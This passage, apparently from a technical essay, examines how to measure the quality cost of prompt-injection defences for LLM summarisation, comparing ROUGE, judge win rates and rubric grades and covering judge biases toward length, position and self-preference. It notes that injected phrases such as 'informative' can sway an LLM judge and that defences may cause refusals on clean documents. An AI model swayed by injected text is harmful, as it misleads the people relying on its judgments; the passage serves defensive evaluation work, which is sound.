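| Mixtral-8x7B, their defence | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DataSentinel | 92.9 | 22.4 |

On Llama-3-8B, the grade falls by five points, but the win rate does not reflect the loss. On Mixtral, the win rate falls by more than the grade, so neither measure is always more sensitive.

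The DataSentinel result is harder to explain. Judging by its standard error, the win rate appears to be an average over all 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, whereas the grade covers only the 208 with outside content. But if the other 597 prompts had the undefended model's win rate, those 208 would need a win rate of about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with a grade of 22.4. The win rate alone would suggest that DataSentinel did almost no harm to quality.

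Datta and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 outputs and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, which is very high agreement after correcting for chance. This is encouraging, but half of the sample came from AlpacaFarm and the rest from several BIPIA tasks, so only a few of the outputs can have been summaries.

### Judges, length and injected text

LLM judges are also biased towards some styles, and this can move their ratings in the opposite direction to ROUGE. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, when people rated two responses as equal but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less than people did. If a defence makes summaries a third longer, as in the invented example, ROUGE may therefore fall while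 some judges' ratings rise.

A preference for longer responses isn't always a bias, since they may be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two possibilities by comparing responses with padded and truncated copies. A judge that selects only for length prefers the padded copy. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded response, and it chose the complete response over the truncated one 96% of the time. Length, completeness or both affected the choices of all five judges.

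The same test would be easy to run on summaries. A researcher could make two copies of each of 50 undefended summaries, then add filler to one copy and delete an important sentence from the other. A suitable judge should prefer the originals to the shortened copies and should not prefer the padded copies to the originals.

The order of the responses also affects the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured the first response on every criterion and gave the same verdict in both orders only 62% to 70% of the time. Each comparison therefore needs to run in both orders, with a changed verdict counted as a tie.

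In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries, and limited the human ones to 95–105 words so that length would have little effect. Eight of the models preferred machine summaries more strongly when they shared fewer words with the human summary. If a defence makes a model's summaries less like the references, such judges might rate them higher even as their ROUGE scores fall.

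Fang and colleagues interpret this as bias, but nobody rated the summaries by hand. Half the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries people have rated below those of good models, so some of the judges' choices may have been right. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found the opposite preference with other models and datasets. Its judges consistently favoured human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, while several models matched or slightly beat people on coherence and conciseness. Separate grades for content and form would therefore be more useful than a single preference.

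A judge may also score its own summaries differently from those of other models. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, whereas Llama-3.1-70B rated its own less favourably. Using a judge other than the model that wrote the summaries avoids this problem, and averaging several judges' scores reduces the influence of any one model's bias.

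With attacked outputs, the judge may also respond to the injected text. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inserting short phrases such as "informative" into a text swayed the verdict, even without an explicit instruction to the judge. A simple check is to delete the attacker's text from a sample of outputs and grade them again on the user's task alone. With a rubric that excludes the injection, the grade should stay about the same. If it falls, the injected text was probably raising it.

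For summaries, ROUGE and a tested judge are therefore more useful together than either is alone, but neither replaces checking facts and counting attacks.

### Score patterns and what they support

In the table, "control" means the undefended model writing in the defended style.

| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Low ROUGE on clean documents, intact facts, control equally low | A change of style | Whether the control's outputs really resemble the defended ones |
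| Lower precision, steady recall, longer outputs | Added text, such as an opening phrase | Whether readers would find the extra text useful |
| Lower recall, steady length, missing facts | Loss of content | Which facts are missing, and whether the defence deleted them from the document |
| A few scores near zero, the rest unchanged | Refusals, empty outputs or encoded text | The refusal rate on clean documents |
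| High ROUGE on attacked documents, high ASR | A successful attack that adds to the summary or changes a few words | Links, amounts, names and verdicts |
| Low ROUGE on attacked documents, low ASR | Refusals, or the defence's usual style | The defended clean score |
| Higher ROUGE after a defence | Outputs closer to the references in wording or length | Whether the facts improved too |
| Lower ROUGE, higher win rate | Better summaries, or a judge that likes their length or style | Padded copies and a human reading |
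| High win rate, low rubric grade | A weak reference model, or averages over different prompts | The number of responses with each grade |
| A difference no larger than between two clean runs | No measurable effect | Whether the interval excludes a loss that would matter |
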